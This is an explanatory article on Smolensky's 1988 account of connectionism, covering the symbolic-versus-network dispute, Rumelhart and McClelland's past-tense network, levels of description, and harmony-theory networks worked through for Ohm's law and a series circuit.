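# Rules and goals as approximate descriptions of neural networks

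## Symbols, networks and the dispute of the 1980s

An artificial neural network consists of many simple processors that pass numbers to one another along connections of adjustable strength. Those numbers determine everything the network does, but people usually describe a trained network in the terms they use for one another, saying that it has learned a rule of grammar or wants to win a game. Such descriptions often predict quite well what the network will do next. How they relate to the underlying numbers became a central question of cognitive science in the 1980s, when renewed interest in networks challenged the older view that minds work by following rules. Paul Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) gave the influential answer that the rules are approximations. The same question now arises about the goals people ascribe to AI systems.

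### Thinking as the manipulation of symbols

Newell and Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, gave the standard statement of the older view in their lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They defined a "physical symbol system" as a machine containing symbols, which are physical patterns that can combine into larger structures called expressions, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for an object in the world or for a process, which the machine can carry out by reading the expression. The machine can therefore store a rule in memory as an expression and follow it, as a computer does when it runs a program.

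Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that anything generally intelligent, including people, would prove on analysis to be a symbol system, and that any symbol system of sufficient size could be organised to be intelligent. They offered this as an empirical claim that evidence might overturn.

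The philosopher Jerry Fodor applied the same idea to human thought. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he argued that people think in an inner language, whose words combine into sentences much as English words do. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a thinker who transforms the inner sentences "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale" into "Moby Dick is a mammal". This step depends only on the form of the sentences, so it works for any others with the same form. Fodor insisted that the sentences are really in the head, but not that the rule of inference is written there too. The machinery may simply be built to carry out the step, as a pocket calculator adds without consulting a written rule. Zenon Pylyshyn, another leading defender of the symbolic approach, later joined Fodor in a well-known critique of neural networks.

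Language looked like the best case for the symbolic approach. An English-speaking child who hears the invented verb "rick" will tend to say "ricked" for the past tense, despite never having heard that form. The obvious explanation is that the child has a rule, "add -ed", and a list of exceptions such as "went". The child cannot state the rule, but on one version of the symbolic view the mind stores it as a proposition, in a code or compartment inaccessible to speech. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), called this the "explicit inaccessible rule view" and built a network to show that the learning of past tenses could be explained without it.

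### Units, weights and patterns

The approach they worked in, connectionism, goes back to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed that small networks of neuron-like elements could compute logical functions such as "and". The elements are now called units. Each unit holds a number, its activation. Each connection between two units has a strength, its weight, which may be positive or negative. One unit's influence on another is its activation times the weight of the connection between them, and the receiving unit adds up all the influences that reach it:

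net input to unit *i* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*w*ᵢⱼ

Here *a*ⱼ is the activation of a sending unit *j*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from *j* to *i*. A simple formula then turns the net input into the activation of unit *i*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a unit with a threshold of 0.65, which has an activation of 1 when its net input is 0.7 and 0 when its net input is 0.2. Other formulas replace the sharp step with a smooth curve, or make the unit switch on with a certain probability.

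To use a network, a researcher sets the activations of the input units so that they encode, say, the sounds of a word, lets the activation spread, and reads the answer off the output units. The answer depends on the weights, which therefore play the part that a program plays in an ordinary computer. Nobody has to write them. The researcher supplies examples, each an input with its correct output, and a learning rule adjusts the weights after each one. Under the "delta rule" the adjustment is

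change in weight = learning rate × (desired activation − actual activation) × activation of the sending unit

Suppose an output unit should be at 1 but is at 0, the sending unit is at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The weight between them rises by 0.1, so the same input will push the output unit a little harder next time. Weights from inactive units don't change. After many passes through the examples, the errors shrink, provided that some set of weights would get every example right.

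In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with only input and output units cannot compute even the simple function "one or the other but not both". Hidden units, which stand between input and output, remove this limit, but they are harder to train because the examples give correct values only for the output units. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented a method for training them, called backpropagation. It works backwards from the error at the output, calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to it, and changes the weights accordingly. After training, the hidden units respond to features of the input that no programmer chose.

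The simplest way for a network of this kind to represent concepts is to give each one its own unit. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes the alternative, in which a concept is a pattern of activation over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts. Suppose that a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning changes the weights on connections from the units active in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the same change makes the network more likely to indicate that gorillas like onions, without any further step of inference. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the new weight changes cancel the earlier ones for the units that all apes share, and liking onions remains associated with the units that distinguish chimpanzees. The fact about chimpanzees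 is therefore spread across many weights, each of which also carries a small part of many other facts.

### A network that learns the past tense

At first, children learning English correctly use a handful of irregular past tenses, such as "went" and "came". As their vocabulary grows, they begin to say "goed" and "comed", and later sometimes "wented". Eventually they return to "went". Psychologists had taken the errors as strong evidence that children had discovered a rule and were applying it too widely.

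Rumelhart and McClelland's network had 460 input units for the root of a verb and 460 output units for its past tense. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, and there were no hidden units. Each unit stood for a combination of three sound features, for example a vowel between two consonants of a certain type, and the network represented a word as the set of combinations it contained. All the weights started at zero. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, such as "go" and "come", going through the list ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times.

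After the first ten passes, the network did well on its ten verbs. When new verbs were added, its performance on the eight irregular verbs among the original ten fell. From about the eleventh pass to the thirtieth, its output was closer to regularised forms such as "goed" and "wented" than to the correct forms. Its performance then recovered, and by the end of training it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland also tested it on 86 verbs that were not in its training set, and it got over 90 percent of the sound features right. Its answers included "catched" and "digged", but it produced both "weeped" and "wept" for "weep", so it had also learned some of the minor patterns among irregular verbs. A few answers were unlike anything a child would say, such as "membled" as one of the past tenses of "mail".

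From the outside, this looks like learning a rule, including overusing it and later mastering its exceptions. A smaller network in the same chapter shows why no rule was needed. It had eight input and eight output units and learned eighteen patterns, seventeen that followed a simple regularity and one that broke it. Trained at first on the exception and one regular pattern, the network learned the two as unrelated associations. When it was then trained on all eighteen, seventeen out of eighteen corrections pushed the shared weights towards the regularity, and within ten passes the network was treating the exception as regular. As it stopped making errors on the regular patterns, they stopped producing corrections, and the exception's corrections had more influence on the weights. After 500 passes, the network got the exception right nearly every time. The same thing happened to "went" in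 the full network, where 336 regular and 84 irregular verbs shared one set of weights.

Rumelhart and McClelland compared the result to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the regular pattern of the cells, but the pattern comes from the forces that balls of wax exert on one another under pressure, and the rule is not part of that process. The comparison is fair for the network, but it is much less certain that children learn in the same way. One reason is that the dip in performance came partly from the abrupt jump from 10 verbs to 420, which Rumelhart and McClelland admitted exaggerated what a child experiences.

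In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince objected that the network could not represent certain words, failed to master the past tense, and could learn rules that no human language contains. They also rejected the network account of errors like "goed", and concluded that the facts about language and how people acquire it are good evidence for mental rules. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won, though the ideas behind the network had by then spread through much of the study of language.

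### Levels of description

Part of the dispute was about what it means to describe one system in two ways. The air in a room, for example, can be described by its temperature or as an enormous number of moving molecules. Temperature reflects the average energy of that motion, so a single molecule is neither warm nor cold. One can predict a good deal from temperature without knowing anything about individual molecules, for instance that the pressure in a sealed tin of air will rise in proportion to the absolute temperature. The prediction is approximate, and it gets worse if the gas is so compressed that the molecules crowd one another. Temperature and pressure do not appear in the laws of motion that govern the molecules, so those laws are not a more exact version of the gas law. The gas law emerges only when one describes very many molecules together.

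Defenders of the symbolic approach instead compared rules and networks to a computer program and the circuits that run it. Pinker and Prince pointed out that nobody would call the program an approximate description of what the computer does. The program and the circuit diagram both describe the computer exactly, at different levels.

Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, had already explained why they thought this comparison misleading. A high-level program corresponds exactly to a machine's low-level instructions if translation software, called a compiler, produced the instructions from the program. If someone had written the instructions directly, there might be no high-level program that corresponded exactly to them. Nature has no compiler, so there is no reason to expect an exact match between a psychologist's rules and the processes beneath them.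 They preferred an analogy from physics, which they credited to Smolensky. Newtonian mechanics is easier to use than quantum theory and agrees with it over much of its range, but it breaks down in some situations, and physicists understand which ones. These analogies don't settle whether a given network relates to its rules as a circuit does to its program or as molecules do to a gas law, so one has to study the network to find out.

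The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a second distinction, between competence, what a system would do under ideal conditions, and performance, what it does with limited time and imperfect input. Someone who knows how to multiply can in principle multiply numbers of any length, but will make mistakes with four-digit numbers when tired and without paper. A theory of competence leaves out these mistakes. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that a mismatch between rule and behaviour need not count against the rule. In a classic experiment from 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko asked young schoolchildren for the past tenses of invented verbs, and they gave the regular form only 51 percent of the time. The children may have known the whole rule and applied it unreliably. Rumelhart and McClelland took the figure to show that children, like their network, are not perfect rule-applying machines,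 but the percentage alone is consistent with both interpretations.

### From these networks to language models

Today's large language models descend from the networks of the 1980s. They also consist of units and weights and learn by backpropagation, but they have many layers and billions of weights or more, and they first learn by predicting the next fragment of text in a huge collection of writing. A network's training distribution is the range of situations that occurred in its training and how often each occurred. An unusual situation is one that is rare in this distribution or absent from it. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change a chosen aspect of its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the network produces an output or takes an action and receives a numerical score, called a reward, instead of a correct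 answer. The weights then change so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

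## Smolensky's claim about exact and approximate levels

Smolensky wrote his 1988 article to state the connectionist position clearly enough for people to argue about it. He said he was not arguing for its scientific merit. He thought it "far from clear" that networks had enough computational power for high-level thinking, and he expected a substantial empirical test to be at least a decade away. He offered numbered hypotheses, an account of which ones conflict, and a few small networks as illustrations. The hypotheses are about human minds, but most of them make sense for any system of units and weights.

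### Conscious rules and intuition

A beginner in physics solves a problem by recalling a law, such as "energy is conserved", and applying it step by step. Smolensky attributes this to a "conscious rule interpreter", which carries out instructions stated in words. Such rules suit science and law because many people can read them, different people can check whether a conclusion follows, and novices can apply them with little experience of the subject. Digital computers follow explicit instructions in much the same way, but faster and without slips. Smolensky thinks this similarity is why computer programs have modelled novices so well.

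An expert often sees the answer without consciously applying any rule. Smolensky calls such processing intuition and assigns it to an "intuitive processor", which he holds responsible for perception, practised movement, fluent speech and nearly all other skilled performance. He rejects the traditional view that this processor works like the conscious one but without awareness, which he labels hypothesis (4), unconscious rule interpretation. Under (4a), the intuitive processor runs programs made of language-like rules, which it reads and carries out in sequence. Under (4b), the symbols in these rules refer to essentially the same concepts that people consciously use for the task. Smolensky (1987), in *Connectionist AI, Symbolic AI, and the Brain*, gives the example of a medical program with a rule to hypothesise infection if there is fever. "Fever" means the same in the program as it does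 to a doctor, and the program operates directly on that symbol.

Smolensky lists reasons why connectionists had given up on (4). AI programs based on it were too brittle to match human experts, much knowledge, especially common sense, had proved impractical to write down as rules, and the hypothesis had given almost no insight into how the brain represents anything. These complaints are about a research programme's results up to 1988; they don't show that (4) is false, and Smolensky doesn't say they do.

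### The subsymbolic hypothesis

Smolensky's alternative, the subsymbolic hypothesis, has three parts. The first, (8a), replaces the rules of (4a) with numbers. The state of the intuitive processor is a list of activations, one for each unit, and a differential equation determines how fast each activation changes, given all the others. The weights are parameters in this equation and make up the processor's knowledge. Learning changes the weights according to a second equation. Researchers almost always ran their networks in discrete time steps, but Smolensky regarded these runs as simulations of a continuous system.

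Hypothesis (8b) replaces the symbols of (4b) with patterns of activation. Each conscious concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Smolensky argues that (8a) makes something like this necessary because each unit can only combine its inputs by a simple formula. If every unit stood for one concept and the weights stood for degrees of association, the network might model how quickly people name words, but not how they answer questions. Symbolic programs get their power from complicated operations on symbols with simple meanings. If the operations are as simple as those in (8a), the meanings have to be complex.

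He illustrates the difference with an example from Pylyshyn. Subtracting a network's pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee should leave the pattern for coffee. The remainder includes features such as hot liquid and a burnt smell, but also brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting from a can of coffee leaves a different remainder. The network therefore represents coffee with a family of overlapping patterns that are similar enough to have similar effects, rather than with a single pattern. In a symbolic program, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs.

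The third part, (8c), concerns what researchers can work out about such patterns. The equations of a network specify how units affect one another and don't mention patterns at all. A researcher who wants to know how patterns interact must calculate it, and can typically do so only approximately. The main obstacle is nonlinearity. In a linear network, the activation of each unit is just the weighted sum of its inputs. If the network's state is a mixture of patterns *p*₁ and *p*₂ in amounts *c*₁ and *c*₂, and *W* is the table of all the weights, then

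*W*(*c*₁*p*₁ + *c*₂*p*₂) = *c*₁*Wp*₁ + *c*₂*Wp*₂

In a linear network, each pattern makes its own contribution, whatever else is present. Smolensky notes that one can then prove that the patterns obey the same kind of laws as the units. But linear networks cannot compute very much, and more useful networks pass each unit's net input through a further function, such as a threshold. The effects of two patterns then no longer simply add up. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 0.65 and each of two patterns contributes 0.4 to its net input. Either pattern alone leaves the unit off, but together they switch it on. A correct statement of the first pattern's effect on this unit must therefore also mention the second, and in a large network it might have to mention hundreds of others.

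Hypothesis (8c) is that a complete, formal and precise description of the intuitive processor is "generally tractable" only at the subconceptual level, the level of units and weights.

### How a conceptual description falls short

Smolensky thinks descriptions at the conceptual level have some value. He expects researchers to derive many of them from the lower level, but expects each one to be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

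An incomplete description covers only some aspects of the processing. For example, "add -ed" describes what the past-tense network does with most regular verbs but leaves out how it produces "wept". An informal description is qualitative, so nobody could use it to calculate an exact output. Smolensky's example comes from a network that he, Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton built from people's descriptions of imagined rooms. It had 40 units, one for each possible feature of a room, such as a window or a toilet. When the units for a ceiling and an oven were switched on, the network also switched on the unit for a coffee cup but not the one for a fireplace. It behaved as though it had a notion of a typical kitchen, although it had no unit for kitchens. The notion is a loose description of a group of states that the network tends to settle into, and Smolensky says that one might even call such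 descriptions "merely metaphorical".

An imprecise description, such as a theory of competence, gives definite predictions, but they hold only approximately or under idealised conditions. Smolensky's main example is a network that answers questions about an electric circuit. Its answers obey the laws of physics when the question is well posed and the network has unlimited time.

An imprecise description is riskier to rely on than an incomplete or informal one, because it makes a definite prediction in every case, including those in which the network will do something else. An incomplete description can be perfectly reliable for the cases it covers, and an informal one makes few definite predictions that could be wrong.

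### "Tractable" and "does not admit"

Smolensky sums up (8a) to (8c) in a single hypothesis, (8), that the intuitive processor is a network of this kind and "does not admit a complete, formal, and precise conceptual-level description". This goes further than (8c). There, "generally tractable" refers to what researchers can work out and use, and "generally" leaves room for exceptions. "Does not admit" seems to mean that no such description exists. In a commentary published with the article, the computer scientist David Touretzky read it this way and objected that (8) was a far stronger claim than its three parts.

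On that reading, (8) is hard to defend for an artificial network. Suppose a network with fixed weights always gives the same past tense for the same verb, and will only ever receive 10,000 verbs. Someone could run it on all of them and list the answers. The list would mention only words, which belong to the conceptual level, and it would be a complete, formal and precise account of what the network produces, even if the network is nonlinear. But the list wouldn't explain how the network works, and someone could make it only by running the network. It doesn't undermine (8c). For a language model, the corresponding list would need an entry for every possible text, so nobody could write it down.

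In his reply to the commentaries, Smolensky chose the weaker reading. He wrote that the existence of exact conceptual-level accounts in principle "is not the issue", and complained that two of his critics had ignored the word "tractable". He was asking whether such accounts exist in a form that scientists can use to build models, make predictions and explain. This reading makes the claim more plausible, but also makes its truth depend on the tools that scientists have. A method for extracting exact and manageable rules from trained networks would count against (8c), and the lack of such a method in 1988 was only weak evidence for the claim.

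### Three systems and three levels

To show how the levels fit together, Smolensky imagines three systems carrying out the same mental process: a brain, a computer running a network model, and an ordinary computer running a symbolic program. His table shows how exact each system's description is at each level.

| Level of description | Brain | Network | Symbolic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual, for intuition | ? | rough approximation | exact |
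| Conceptual, for conscious rule-following | ? | good approximation | exact |
| Subconceptual | good approximation | exact | – |
| Neural | exact | – | – |

The question marks come from an earlier version of the table by Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*. He also states how the descriptions of the different systems match. Here "≈" means that two descriptions agree to a good approximation, and "~" that they agree only crudely:

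- (14a) brain at the neural level = neural model
- (14b) brain at the subconceptual level ≈ network at the subconceptual level
- (14c) network at the conceptual level ≈ symbolic program at the conceptual level (conscious rule-following)
- (14d) network at the conceptual level ~ symbolic program at the conceptual level (intuition)

Relation (14a) is true by definition, because a neural model is a description of the brain at the neural level. Smolensky called relation (14b) a goal for future research and said that even a rough match would be consistent with his view. He had compared the networks of the time with the cerebral cortex and found several differences. For instance, neurons have positions in space that strongly affect their connections, while the networks' units have no positions. His disagreement with the symbolic approach is about (14d), and he would be wrong if a symbolic program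 described a network's intuition exactly.

The table also shows which level of description is needed to predict exactly what a system will do. Smolensky points out that one can ignore everything below the highest level that has an exact description. For a symbolic program this is the conceptual level, so defenders of the symbolic approach saw no need to study hardware. For a network it is the subconceptual level, so exact predictions require the activations and weights but don't depend on whether the units are physical devices or numbers in a computer's memory.

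In humans, two approximations separate a psychologist's rule from the neurons. The subconceptual level approximates the neural level, and the conceptual level approximates the subconceptual level. In an artificial network, only the approximation between the conceptual and subconceptual levels remains, because the units and weights do not model anything beneath them. Smolensky's claim is therefore easier to test on artificial networks than on people, and it could be true of these networks even if they were poor models of the brain.

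### The comparison with physics

Smolensky compares the relation between network and symbolic models to that between quantum and classical mechanics. Rumelhart and McClelland had already used this analogy, but he develops it further. In his reply he explains that he chose Newtonian mechanics because it is "scientifically rock-solid" and indispensable for explanation, yet not literally true. It assumes rigid bodies and quantities with fully determinate values, which do not exist according to quantum theory. He did not intend the insult to symbolic theories that some readers saw in the comparison.

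Newtonian mechanics emerges from the deeper theory in a limit where, loosely speaking, masses become very large and speeds very small. Smolensky suggests several corresponding limits for networks: the number of units or the strength of the connections grows without bound, the network has unlimited time to settle on an answer or to learn, and the overlap between stored patterns shrinks to zero, so that memories stop interfering with one another. As a network approaches these limits, its soft tendencies come to look like hard rules. An actual network never reaches the limits, so the rules describe it only approximately.

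A network's lower level does not follow the higher-level laws more exactly, just as molecules do not follow the gas law more exactly than the gas does. The weights of the past-tense network, for example, do not contain a more precise version of "add -ed". Smolensky contrasts this with a game-playing program, whose parts generate possible moves, evaluate them, and so on. Every part can be described in terms of the game. The explanation turns to operations on lists only at the lowest level, where the change hardly matters. An accurate explanation of a network's skilled play has to switch much sooner from moves and threats to units that individually represent neither.

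The analogy with Newtonian mechanics makes the theory of networks look more developed than it was in 1988. Physicists can calculate how large the error in Newtonian mechanics will be for a given planet or particle. Smolensky says that the theory of networks should likewise establish where symbolic approximations are valid and explain why, but at the time he could illustrate this only with small networks.

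### Why networks are not "mere implementations"

Many defenders of the symbolic approach were willing to accept networks as a kind of hardware. Smolensky states their view as hypothesis (10), that valid network models merely implement symbolic programs, which give exact and complete accounts at the conceptual level. He rejects it because it contradicts his own hypothesis (8c), and he admits that (10), if correct, would be a "genuine defeat" for the research he describes.

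Smolensky uses "implementation" in the strict sense it has in computing, where it guarantees that the program describes exactly what the machine does at that level. Newtonian mechanics is not guaranteed to be an exact description in this way under quantum theory. He calls this looser relation "refinement", meaning that the lower-level laws can be used to show that the higher-level laws hold in certain circumstances and to a certain accuracy.

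Digital computers and networks can simulate each other, but Smolensky argues that this doesn't make the dispute empty, because one has to consider what the symbols mean. When an ordinary computer simulates a network, the symbols in its program stand for activations and weights, not for verbs or voltages, so the program is not of the kind that (4b) describes. One could also translate a symbolic program into a network, but that network would have an exact conceptual-level description, so it would not be of the kind that (8) describes. Both kinds of network are possible, and it is an open question which kind the human mind is, or which kind training produces in an artificial network.

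### Limitivism and its rivals

In answering replies to the article, Smolensky had to say where he stood between two more familiar views. Implementationalism is the view that a network which behaves as if it followed rules does so by running a symbol system exactly. Eliminativism is the view that science should drop symbolic descriptions, because nothing in the system corresponds to them and any resemblance is accidental. Smolensky rejects both and calls his own view "limitivist", because it treats symbolic descriptions as approximations that become exact only in a limit. Touretzky's commentary misread this middle position as eliminativist, while another commentator misread it as a strong form of implementationalism.

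Limitivists agree with eliminativists that the symbols do not literally exist at the lower level, but they still accept explanations that refer to symbols. Smolensky argues that one may use a rule to explain what happens in circumstances where the lower-level laws imply that the rule holds approximately. He expects this to be the only explanation available for most events, because calculations at the lower level are too hard. In *Connectionist AI, Symbolic AI, and the Brain*, he applies the same view to everyday talk of goals and beliefs. He accepts that accounts of goals and beliefs will be approximate, but expects network models to account accurately for the behaviour itself.

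The three views also lead to different research. Suppose a symbolic program models how people understand sentences. An implementationalist would break the program into its basic operations and build networks to perform them. A limitivist would ask which aspects of human performance the program gets right and which it misses, then look for a network that reproduces the program's successes by different means and perhaps captures the rest. An eliminativist would disregard the program. Smolensky also describes a "revisionist" view, in which networks help to correct symbolic theories until they are exact. One version keeps a symbolic system in control and uses networks for tasks such as perception and memory.

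Nearly four decades later, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which Smolensky co-wrote, found that symbolic structures closely approximate the internal representations of several kinds of trained network, including large language models. When the approximations replaced the original representations, the networks' behaviour changed little. This counts against the eliminativist view that any resemblance to symbolic structure is accidental. It fits limitivism but does not by itself rule out implementationalism, because a better symbolic description might match exactly.

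### The exception for conscious rule-following

Smolensky expects rule descriptions to fit conscious rule-following well (relation 14c). He proposes that the network responsible for intuition also follows rules, by combining language with memory. If he had added a separate symbolic system for rule-following, he would have had to explain how it communicates with the network, how practice turns conscious rules into intuition, and why people make mistakes in logic.

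Smolensky assumes a network that can represent sentences as patterns of activation and carry out instructions it receives in words. Someone gives it a rule of the form "if this condition holds, do that action", and it stores the sentence. When part of a stored pattern becomes active, the network's connections restore the rest. A situation in which the condition holds therefore activates the part of the pattern that represents the condition, which brings back the whole sentence. The network interprets the sentence and acts on it, as if an instructor had just spoken the rule, and the new situation may call up another rule. These steps happen one after another because the network can interpret only one instruction at a time.

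In this case the rule is one of the causes of the behaviour. A pattern that encodes the sentence becomes active, stays active while the network interprets it, and leads to the action. The past-tense network has no such pattern for "add -ed". A rule description can therefore be accurate for one process in a network and only a rough summary of another.

Smolensky calls knowledge stored as rules S-knowledge. A network can acquire it quickly, perhaps by repeating a sentence a few times, but has to apply the rules one by one. He calls the other kind P-knowledge. It consists of constraints encoded in connections that lead directly from input to output, and the network can apply thousands of these constraints in parallel. Both kinds are stored in the weights. P-knowledge takes much longer to learn, because the network must meet each constraint in many contexts before the connections work well together.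 It also remains dependent on context, whereas a stored rule is the same in every context. Smolensky explains a child's change from "went" to "goed" as the result of old connections having to work in a different context, rather than the loss of a rule.

Smolensky's account of how an English speaker learns to pronounce Chinese names shows the two kinds of knowledge working together. The reader memorises rules for the letters Q and X, which become S-knowledge, and reads ordinary English text with P-knowledge. When a name begins with Q, the intuitive process fails to settle quickly on a pronunciation, which gives the slower rule interpreter time to act. With practice, the weights adjust and the reader no longer needs the rule. Smolensky predicts that at first the reader will be aware of using the rule, and other conscious tasks will interfere with it. He also predicts that the reader would make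 many more mistakes if the rules gave new sounds to letters such as T and K, which English readers can pronounce in more contexts. If he is right, someone who can state a rule may still break it because intuition produced an answer first.

In the 1980s this was mostly a proposal. Smolensky conceded that researchers could not yet build a network with the necessary command of language, and most existing networks did not use stated rules. Language models now routinely follow written instructions, but this doesn't show that they use the mechanism he described.

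Even in conscious rule-following, the choice of rule is intuitive. The network's memory retrieves whichever rule best matches the situation. Retrieval is sensitive to context and can produce a rule even when none matches very well. Smolensky regards this as an advantage over symbolic systems, because the network can respond sensibly to situations that its rules do not quite cover. Predicting what the network will do therefore requires knowing both its stored rules and which of them it will retrieve, which depends on the weights.

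## A worked case: a network that reasons about a circuit

The electric circuit in Smolensky's main example has a battery and two resistors, *R*₁ and *R*₂, in series, so the same current flows through both. A typical question is what happens to the current, and to the voltage across each resistor, if *R*₂ increases while *R*₁ and the battery's voltage stay the same. A physics student would work this out from equations such as Ohm's law, *V* = *IR*, where *V* is the voltage across a resistor, *I* is the current through it and *R* is its resistance. *A Parallel Model of Sequential Problem Solving* (Riley and Smolensky, 1984) describes the network, which models an expert's intuition and usually gets the right answer without using any stored equation.

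### Feature units and knowledge atoms

The network applies harmony theory, a mathematical framework for networks that complete partial descriptions. Smolensky (1986) gives the full theory in *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*. A harmony network has two layers. The lower layer consists of feature units, which describe the situation and each have the value +1 or −1. The upper layer consists of units that Smolensky calls knowledge atoms, which are either active (1) or inactive (0). Each atom represents part of a possible description as a pattern of values for a few features. An atom has a positive connection to each feature that is +1 in its pattern, a negative connection to each feature that is −1, and no connection to features that the pattern leaves open.

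A researcher poses a question by fixing the feature units it mentions and letting the other units change. Because the connections work in both directions, an atom tends to become active when the features match its pattern, and an active atom pushes its features towards that pattern. A partly filled-in answer therefore activates some atoms, these fill in more of the answer, and the additions may activate other atoms or switch some off.

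Each connection acts as a soft constraint, a weighted preference that other constraints can override. Smolensky points out that a soft constraint implies nothing on its own, because only the whole set has consequences. Adding a constraint can cancel a conclusion that the others supported. A hard rule, by contrast, has consequences on its own. Someone who knows that the current and the resistance both rose can conclude from *V* = *IR* that the voltage rose, whatever other rules there are.

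### Harmony and temperature

The harmony of a state measures how well the active atoms fit the features:

*H* = Σ *σ* × (*m* − *κ*), summed over the active atoms

Here *σ* is the strength of an atom and *m* is its match with the current features. The match is the number of the atom's connections that agree with the features minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of connections, so it ranges from −1 (none agree) to 1 (all agree). Activating an atom raises the harmony only if its match exceeds the threshold *κ*, which is the same for all atoms. With *κ* = 0, more than half of the atom's connections must agree with the features, and with *κ* = 0.5, more than three quarters must. If *κ* is close enough to 1, all of them must.

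The units change their values partly at random. When a unit updates, it compares the harmony the network would have with each of its two possible values. It usually takes the better value but sometimes takes the worse one. If these updates continue for long enough, the probability of finding the network in a given state becomes proportional to exp(*H*/*T*), where *T* is a number that Smolensky calls the computational temperature. The odds between two states are therefore

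*P*(state 1) / *P*(state 2) = exp((*H*₁ − *H*₂)/*T*)

Smolensky has a simple argument for the exponential. If a network consists of two parts with no connections between them, the harmony of the whole is the sum of the harmonies of the parts. The parts are also independent, so the probability of the whole state should be the product of their probabilities. The exponential functions are the only continuous functions that turn sums into products.

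At a high temperature, differences in harmony hardly matter and the network moves between states almost at random, while at a low temperature it spends nearly all its time in the states of highest harmony. A run starts hot and cools gradually so that the network can undo early mistakes. Smolensky proves that if *T* falls to zero slowly enough, the network ends in a state of highest harmony with probability 1.

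### One law worked out by hand

A network for Ohm's law alone is small enough to calculate. *V*, *I* and *R* can each go up (+) or down (−), which gives eight combinations. The law excludes two of them: the voltage cannot fall when current and resistance both rise, and it cannot rise when both fall. Each of the other six combinations becomes an atom with strength 1, and the threshold is 0.5. The table shows how much each atom would add to the harmony if it were active, with *I* and *R* fixed as up and *V* left open.

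| Atom's pattern (*V*, *I*, *R*) | Contribution if *V* is up | Contribution if *V* is down |
|---|---|---|
| + + + | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| + + − | −0.17 | −0.83 |
| + − + | −0.17 | −0.83 |
| − + − | −0.83 | −0.17 |
| − − + | −0.83 | −0.17 |
| − − − | −1.50 | −0.83 |

With *V* up, the best state has only the first atom active, and its harmony is 0.5. With *V* down, activating any atom would lower the harmony, so the best state has none active and a harmony of 0. The odds of the first state over the second are exp(0.5), or about 1.6 to 1, at *T* = 1, and exp(5), or about 148 to 1, at *T* = 0.1. If we instead compare the total probability of all states with *V* up to that of all states with *V* down, the odds are about 1.2 to 1 at *T* = 1 and 126 to 1 at *T* = 0.1.

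As the temperature approaches zero, the odds grow without limit, and the rule "if current and resistance rise, voltage rises" comes to hold without exception. The rule therefore describes the low-temperature limit of the network's behaviour. At any temperature above zero, the network follows the probability formula exactly and the rule only approximately. No unit contains the rule, which depends as much on the two patterns without an atom as on the six with one.

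Adding another atom can also override the conclusion. Suppose we add a seventh atom with a strength of 2 for an illegal pattern (current and resistance up, voltage down). The best state with *V* down now has a harmony of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is higher than 0.5. The network will favour the opposite answer, although all six original atoms are still in place.

If *I* is up and *R* is down, one atom fits perfectly with *V* up and another with *V* down. Both answers have a harmony of 0.5, and they are equally likely at every temperature. This is reasonable, because Ohm's law doesn't determine how *V* changes without the sizes of the other changes. But the network still answers "up" on about half the runs and "down" on the rest.

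Suppose all three variables are fixed in an illegal combination, with current and resistance up and voltage down. No atom fits perfectly, and the best state has every atom inactive and a harmony of 0. In classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that applied the rules of logic without safeguards could deduce anything from these inputs. The contradiction has no such effect in the network, where it only makes the harmony lower than for a legal combination.

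The last result depends on the threshold. Three atoms match the illegal combination on two variables out of three, and with *κ* = 0 each would add a third to the harmony. The illegal state would then have a harmony of 1, compared with 5/3 for the legal state with all three variables up. For only perfect matches to count, *κ* must exceed 1 − 2/*n*, where *n* is the largest number of connections that any atom has. Here *n* is 3, so a threshold of 0.5 is high enough.

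### The full circuit model

The full model describes the circuit with seven quantities: the two resistances and their total, the voltages across each resistor and across the battery, and the current. Each can go up, go down or stay the same. Two feature units encode this for each quantity, one for whether it changed and one for whether it went up, making 14 in total.

Five equations connect the quantities. Three are Ohm's law, applied to each resistor and to the whole circuit. The fourth is Kirchhoff's law, that the voltages across the resistors add up to the battery's voltage. The fifth is that the two resistances add up to the total resistance. Each equation involves three quantities, and 13 of the 27 combinations of up, down and same are consistent with it. The model has one atom for each consistent combination, 65 in total, all with strength 1.

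An atom has at most six connections, so only perfect matches count once the threshold exceeds 2/3. Riley and Smolensky began with a low threshold, so that approximate matches also counted, and raised it to 0.75 during the run while lowering the temperature from 4.0 to 0.25. Peter DeMarzo, who worked on the model with them, found that it did better with the threshold at 0.75 throughout.

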